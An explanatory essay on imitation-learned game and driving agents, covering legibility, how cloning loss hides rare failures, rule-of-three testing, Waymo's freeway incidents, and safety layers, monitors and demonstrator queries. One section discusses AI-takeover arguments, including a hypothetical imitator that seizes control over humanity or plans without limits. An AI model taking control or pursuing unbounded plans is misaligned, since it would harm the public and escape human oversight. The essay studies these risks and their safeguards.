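Observers often need to know an agent's goal as well as its next movement. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion, which is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer quickly infer the goal. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

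The junction shows how. Suppose that, two seconds away, 20% of drivers who are going to yield have already begun to slow, compared with 2% of those who aren't. The other drivers in both groups are holding their speed. Since 70% of drivers yield overall, Bayes' rule gives

P(yield | slowing) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.02) ≈ 96%.

A car holding its speed has about a 66% probability of yielding. Only one in five yielding drivers slows early, so slowing early is the less predictable way to yield, but it is much more legible. An agent cloned from these drivers would usually leave others unsure whether it would yield, just as people do. An agent that always slowed early before yielding would match human statistics less well but be easier to understand.

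Exaggerating a robot's movement helps people understand its goal only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), a program planned robot movements that departed from the expected path to make the goal clearer. Novice observers understood the goal better when the departure stayed within a limit, but larger departures confused them and made them less confident about what the robot was doing.

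### The missing experiment

No study appears to have measured both how human-like an imitation-trained game or driving agent is and how accurately people can predict what it will do. Judges in Turing-style tests decided which player looked human, but they weren't asked to predict the player's next action. Participants in forecasting studies did make predictions, but the agents they watched hadn't learned from recordings of people.

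An experiment could compare four kinds of player, all starting from the same saved situations: people, a cloned agent, a reinforcement-learning agent of similar skill and a scripted bot. One group of observers would watch each clip up to a pause, then estimate the probability that the player would be taking each of a few possible actions half a second, two seconds and five seconds after that point. A separate group would judge how human each player looked, so that answering one question didn't affect the other.

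The researchers could estimate p for each agent by running it many times from the paused moment, and for people by having many players continue from the same position. They could then separate the observers' error, (q − p)², from the player's randomness. If observers made smaller errors about the clone than about the reinforcement-learning agent, that would support the claim that the clone resembles human players.

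The same data could show whether observers wrongly expect the clone to behave like a person. Suppose people yield to a waiting pedestrian 95% of the time and the clone yields 60% of the time, but observers predict 90% for the clone. To test whether the clone's resemblance to people caused this overestimate, researchers could randomly assign observers to watch either some of its most human-looking runs or some of its clumsiest, then have everyone forecast the same new situations. If the first group expected the clone to yield more often than the second group did, its human-like manner would have made them overconfident about its caution.

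## Whether resemblance on average limits behaviour in rare situations

A human-like agent will usually behave in ordinary ways, because most situations are ordinary. But a claim that its behaviour is bounded must also hold in rare situations.

### The case for relying on imitation

Drivers almost never steer into a crowd, so a good imitation of a driver should almost never do so either. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have debated a much more ambitious version of this argument. In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), Michael Cohen asks whether many fast imitations of people working at computers could stop anyone from building dangerous AI. He thought running these imitations would be "pretty safe".

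Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give the strongest argument that resemblance on average limits behaviour in rare situations. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who had it would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be very easy to tell from a person. Training pushes the imitator to be indistinguishable from people, so anyone who predicts such a catastrophe has to explain how training could fail so badly.

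David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) offers one explanation. People plan, so a flexible model that learns to predict their decisions will probably learn some kind of planning, though perhaps not exactly the human kind. A person might plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something. The model might learn a version without those limits, which could be simpler to represent. Krueger also allowed that such mistakes might be harmless.

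Cohen replied in the comments on his own post that the data would quickly rule out this kind of planner, because people planning without limits would sometimes do extreme things, and in the recordings they don't. Krueger called this a very good argument but was not sure it settled the matter. He suggested that a neural network might discover general planning first and later refine it into human planning, with a dangerous period in between.

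Cohen's reply is convincing where the two kinds of planner would act differently in recorded situations, but much weaker where they differ only in situations that the recordings lack. Suppose one driving policy has learned "go round a stopped vehicle if there is room", and another has learned the same rule with an exception for police cars that are holding back traffic. If the recordings contain no such police cars, both policies predict the recorded driving equally well. Training may even produce the simpler policy, which lacks the exception.

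The argument also applies only to agents that do nothing but imitate. Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planning agents trained by reinforcement learning far more dangerous. Their argument doesn't cover an agent like VPT, which learned from rewards after cloning, unless something else keeps it close to human behaviour.

### How little a rare disaster adds to the training loss

Suppose that people take action a with probability h(a). A cloned policy copies these probabilities, except that it moves a share e of its total probability to actions that no person took. Each human action then has a probability of (1 − e)h(a), so the average training loss rises by

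−ln(1 − e) ≈ e.

If e is 0.0001, the loss rises by 0.0001. The formula doesn't include the harm that the new actions do, so the rise is the same whether the agent sounds its horn for no reason or drives off a bridge.

A developer would struggle to notice such a small rise. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 across decisions, a test on a million independent decisions estimates the average only to within about 0.002, which is 20 times the rise. The developer also doesn't know what loss a perfect imitation would have, so they have nothing to compare the result with.

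The imitation loss heavily penalises a policy for giving a low probability to something people did, but barely penalises it for giving a small probability to something they never do. Reversing the comparison would fix this. The reversed loss is the sum over actions of π(a) × ln[π(a)/h(a)], where π(a) is the policy's probability of action a and h(a) is people's. It is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an action people never take. But this sum can't be calculated from recordings alone, because an action missing from them may be one that people take once in a million times.

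In the example so far, the bad actions were spread evenly over all situations. The loss is no better at detecting a policy that almost always fails in one uncommon situation. Suppose lane closures make up one in 10,000 recorded moments, and the policy gives the driver's action a probability of 1% there and drives into the closure the other 99% of the time. Each such moment adds about 4.6 to the total loss, so together they raise the average by less than 0.0005. If the recordings contain no lane closures, the policy can do anything at a lane closure without changing the loss.

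Total variation distance has a similar weakness. If the distance between the agent's behaviour and people's is e, the agent can, with probability up to e, cause an event that people never cause. At a distance of 0.0001, even the best possible classifier would correctly identify whether a person or the agent made a single decision only 50.005% of the time.

The distance also treats a rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% about the same as a rise from one in a billion to 1%. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) argue in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that the second rise should worry us much more. People tolerate events that have a one-in-ten chance of happening, but they keep the chance of most devastating events below 1%. They may also have very good reasons for never doing a particular thing.

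#### From one decision to many

An agent that drives or plays for long enough makes a great many decisions. If each of 100,000 independent decisions has a 0.0001 chance of being disastrous, the expected number of disasters is ten. The probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ 99.995%.

CAT-K, the traffic model that chooses a movement every half-second, would make that many decisions in about 14 hours of driving. To keep the chance of any disaster in that time below 1%, e would have to be about one in ten million.

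Real mistakes aren't independent. They may cluster in a few kinds of situation, and an early mistake can lead the agent into unfamiliar situations where it makes more. Clustering would leave many 14-hour stretches free of disasters and concentrate them in others, but the expected number would still be ten.

### What a clean test can rule out

Testing the finished agent is the obvious way to look for rare failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

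(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The *Counter-Strike* bot MLMove played 1,430 different test rounds. If none of them had contained some serious fault, such as a player shooting a teammate on purpose, the upper limit would be 3/1,430, or 0.21%. The test couldn't exclude a failure rate of 0.2%, because an agent with that rate would get through 1,430 rounds without a failure about 6% of the time.

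MLMove played a round five times from each of 1,430 starting positions, but the resulting 7,150 runs are not 7,150 independent trials. More repetitions won't reveal a fault that appears only in a position outside those 1,430.

The required number of trials grows quickly as the acceptable rate falls. Excluding a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and excluding one in ten million takes about 30 million. The rule also applies only to the mix of situations in the test, so clean trials on sunny days put no limit on the rate in snow.

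### Hundreds of millions of miles

Road deaths are so rare per mile that their rate is very hard to measure by driving. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. The rule of three gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

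That is the best case, because it assumes the cars kill no one. If they do kill people, estimating their death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much easier to study because human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would show a rate below the human one.

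In November 2026, Fortune reported on Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, a distance that seemed out of reach in 2016. The analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. At the national rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 208 reported injuries but only about three deaths over that distance. That is enough injuries to detect such a large reduction. Even with no deaths, though, the distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that the cars' death rate was no higher than the human one.

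Despite the good average, the cars also failed repeatedly in an uncommon situation. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, although Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that another car had tried to pass a police traffic break. The department called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets.

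Waymo says that these incidents caused no injuries or collisions, though a worker standing in the wrong place could have been hurt. If Waymo is right, the incidents don't appear in the injury figures, and figures from another 270 million miles wouldn't have revealed them.

Three cars entered the same closure, so their errors may not be independent. Confusing signs can mislead several people too, but copies of one program are more alike than people are, so they are more likely to repeat a mistake. A fleet that passes the same closure a hundred times has tested only one closure, so counting each pass as a separate trial would make the upper limit from the rule of three far too low.

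Waymo's driving system does not rely on imitation alone, so its record is not direct evidence about behavioural cloning. But the same statistical limits apply to any driver, and no cloned agent discussed so far has driven anywhere near 270 million real miles.

### What could provide a bound

#### Asking the demonstrator

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that asks its demonstrator, the person it imitates, for help when it is uncertain. It starts with a set of weighted models of how the demonstrator might behave. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the models that predicted the action well gain weight. At each step, the imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of the highest-weighted models assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

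Here is an example with two models of a driver.

| | Brake | Hold speed | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Imitator acts alone | 60% | 10% | 0% |

The last row adds up to 70%, so the imitator asks the driver for help the other 30% of the time. If model A is correct, the driver brakes in 90% of those cases. The car therefore brakes 60% + 0.3 × 90% = 87% of the time, holds its speed 13% of the time and never swerves.

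The imitator's probability of taking any given action without asking never exceeds the demonstrator's probability of taking it, as long as the correct model is among those the imitator considers. If θ is the probability of asking, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in control. In the table, holding speed reaches this limit, at 1.3 times the demonstrator's 10%. These factors multiply over a drive, so if the values of θ add up to at most 2, a crash is at most exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as with the human driver. Unlike a limit on average loss, this limit on an event's probability falls as the event becomes rarer among human drivers.

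The imitator would be useless if it kept asking forever, so Cohen and colleagues prove that it asks less and less. Let |A| be the number of possible actions and w the weight that the correct model has at the start. A threshold α decides which models the imitator considers, and a smaller α means that it considers more of them. Over the imitator's entire life, the expected sum of θ³ is at most

s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

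The correct model stays under consideration forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. Given that it does, a further theorem sets an upper limit on the probability of any bad event within a fixed number of steps. This limit approaches zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator approaches zero. Unlike earlier theory, these theorems don't assume that the imitator can start again after a mistake.

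The proven limits are very loose. With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the correct model stays under consideration with 99% probability, but s is about 504 billion. Since θ³ can't exceed 1, the imitator could query the demonstrator at every step for 504 billion steps without breaking the limit, which is about 1,600 years at ten decisions a second. The limit on bad events is even weaker. Over 1,000 decisions, it excludes nothing unless the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about 1 in 10^345,000.

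These are worst cases, and the imitator did much better in a toy example. It learned to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of the employee who normally chose. A client would quit if the choices clearly didn't follow the pattern they wanted. In 20 runs of roughly 12,300 requests each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

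The theorems also have demanding assumptions. The correct model must be in the collection from the start, which Cohen and colleagues accept is unrealistic in many settings. Someone has to choose a suitable α without knowing w. The limit on bad events also requires an action to have the same effects whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Tracking so many models is infeasible for large neural policies, so any practical version would be an approximation without the same guarantee.

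The demonstrator must be available too, which is a serious drawback in driving. A car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 28 metres in one second, so a person who takes two seconds to understand the question will often answer too late. A game agent could pause the game, at least when it plays alone.

An approximation that takes less compute is to clone several policies and ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment in which this made an imitator more robust. But when Ahmed and Begum (2026) tried it with five policies for a robot arm in *TAIL-Safe*, disagreement predicted failures barely better than chance. The policies tended to agree on the wrong action. This is a problem for the approach in general, because policies cloned from the same recordings can share the same gaps.

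#### Matching the worst human outcomes

Developers can compare the worst outcomes instead of the averages. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) mentions methods from 2017 and 2019 that try to match an expert's tail risk. A common measure of tail risk is the average outcome in the worst 1% of cases.

Suppose people have a scrape that causes 1 unit of damage in 10% of their drives, while an agent has a crash that causes 100 units in 0.1% of its drives. Both average 0.1 units per drive. In their worst 1% of drives, people average 1 unit and the agent averages 10, so comparing those drives shows a problem that the overall average doesn't.

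If the match succeeds, the agent's worst drives are about as bad as people's worst drives. This doesn't rule out any particular action. The developer also has to decide how bad each outcome is and collect enough bad outcomes to measure. The worst 0.1% of 10,000 drives is only ten drives, which probably won't include a disaster that happens once in a million drives.

Brown and colleagues developed another method, which infers what the demonstrators value. People rank recordings from worse to better, and the program generates many possible reward functions that fit the rankings. It can then give a lower limit on the agent's performance that holds with, say, 95% probability across those reward functions. They tested this on Atari games and found that it could help detect agents that exploited a mistaken reward. The limit depends on the features the program learned from the recordings. If no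 feature represents a rare kind of harm, none of the generated reward functions will penalise that harm.

#### Safety layers

A safety layer checks each action and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, built one for an agent that imitates motorway drivers. An action counts as safe if the agent could still avoid a collision afterwards, for example by making an emergency stop, even if the other drivers did the worst thing the model allows.

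Steering and braking commands can take infinitely many values, so the program checks a sample and uses the results to infer whether nearby commands are safe. Let D(a) measure the worst danger that can follow action a, with zero or less meaning no collision. If D changes by at most γ for each unit of change in the action, and D(a) = −2, then every action within 2/γ of a is also safe.

The result is a worst-case guarantee, which no amount of ordinary test driving can give. The guarantee holds if the agent perceives the scene correctly, the model of how vehicles move is right, and other drivers stay within the assumed limits. Long planning horizons can make the layer very cautious, because γ may grow exponentially with the number of steps. If a small difference can grow by 10% per step, the proven safe zone around each checked action may be 117 times smaller after 50 steps.

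The layer also makes the agent less human-like whenever people would have taken the risk. Geiger and Straehle point out that this could bias a simulation of real traffic, although agents trained only by imitation can crash unrealistically often. In their tests on recorded motorway traffic, the agent with the layer imitated people nearly as well as agents without one. They recommend using the layer during training too, because adding it only afterwards can push the agent into situations it never learned to handle. The imitation error can then grow with the square of the length of the drive instead of in proportion to it.

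A safety layer protects only against the harms it is defined to prevent. A layer that only prevents collisions would let a car drive into an empty construction closure, because there is nothing to hit until a worker steps out.

#### Monitors of familiar situations

A monitor intervenes when the agent leaves the conditions under which it is known to work. Ahmed and Begum's TAIL-Safe does this for a robot arm that learned from people to pick up sweets and put objects in a bowl. It scores whether the arm's camera can see the object, whether the image resembles those in the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is in a good position. A neural network predicts the lowest combined score for the rest of the attempt. If the prediction is negative, the program adjusts the action in small steps until the prediction becomes positive, and stops the robot if ten steps aren't enough.

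When the researchers moved and turned the objects, the robot succeeded in 20% to 25% of attempts without the monitor. With the monitor, it succeeded in all 200 simulated and 50 real attempts for each task. By the rule of three, though, 50 attempts without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. On separate data, the monitor classed 0.84% of unsafe cases as safe.

Ahmed and Begum describe their guarantee as empirical, not formal. It covers objects within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their usual positions. In more unusual situations, where objects fall outside that range, the monitor itself becomes unreliable.

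*To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) uses the stronger term "execution guarantee" for a related method. The method keeps the robot where its goal is visible and recognisable, and assumes that nothing new blocks the view. It guarantees only that the policy will reach its own best success rate. For one policy on a real robot in an uncluttered workspace, the method raised success from about 60% to about 86%, so roughly one attempt in seven still failed.

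Scenes that look familiar can also be unsafe. A monitor that checks only for strange images might not react to a construction closure, which may look much like an ordinary stretch of road with a few cones beside it. But if the monitor is very sensitive, the car may stop whenever an unusual lorry appears, which is dangerous on a motorway.

#### Searching for failures

Developers can create rare situations instead of waiting for them to arise. Ahmed and Begum needed examples of failure to train their monitor, so they built a simulated copy of the robot's surroundings and deliberately disturbed the policy there, which posed no risk to the real robot. About 40% of the roughly 500 runs per task failed.

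The overall failure rate is the sum, over all situations s, of

P(s) × P(failure | s).

Suppose a type of closure comes up once in a million miles, and an agent drives into it 10% of the time. Ordinary driving would produce one failure every ten million miles on average, while a simulator that starts each run at the closure would produce one every ten runs. If a corrected agent then gets through 300 different simulated closures without a failure, its failure rate at closures is probably below 1%, or fewer than one failure per 100 million miles. Showing this on the road would take about 300 million miles without a failure.

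The saving depends on knowing how often closures occur and on having a realistic simulator. Ahmed and Begum's simulator wrongly predicted success for 8% of the real grasps that failed. More fundamentally, finding one failure doesn't prove that there are no others. The 300 runs give no information about police traffic breaks, fallen trees or anything else that nobody thought to simulate.

### Human behaviour has harmful tails too

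An agent that only did things a person would do could still be dangerous. Kalra and Paddock report 32,719 road deaths in the United States in 2013, and alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If a perfect imitation of American drivers had driven all the miles they drove that year, it would have killed about as many people, and it would sometimes have driven as drunk people do.

Cloning can also spread one person's bad habit across a whole fleet. Suppose one driver in 1,000 always runs red lights. The police can find that driver and take away their licence. A policy cloned from all 1,000 drivers, with no way to tell them apart, would give every car about a 0.1% chance of running each red light. Removing the driver's recordings would fix this, but only if someone noticed the habit before training.

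The restraint people show in recordings may also depend on their circumstances. In the replies to Cohen and Hutter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, one reader objected that people may have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, not because they didn't want to. The reader still thought imitators were probably safe, because they were unlikely to become powerful enough. Another pointed out that some people do want mass death, so it matters whom an AI imitates. Driving data has the same problem on a much smaller scale, since recordings from congested streets can't show how fast those drivers would go on an empty road at night.

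Several people who commented on Cohen's original post worried that humans are not safe in extreme or unusual situations. This matters for driving agents because a driver whose brakes fail, or who suddenly meets a car on the wrong side of the road, may panic and react in a way that is worse than doing nothing. Even a perfect record of what people did in such emergencies may contain few good examples, so a developer who wants an agent to behave well in them has to decide what it should do.
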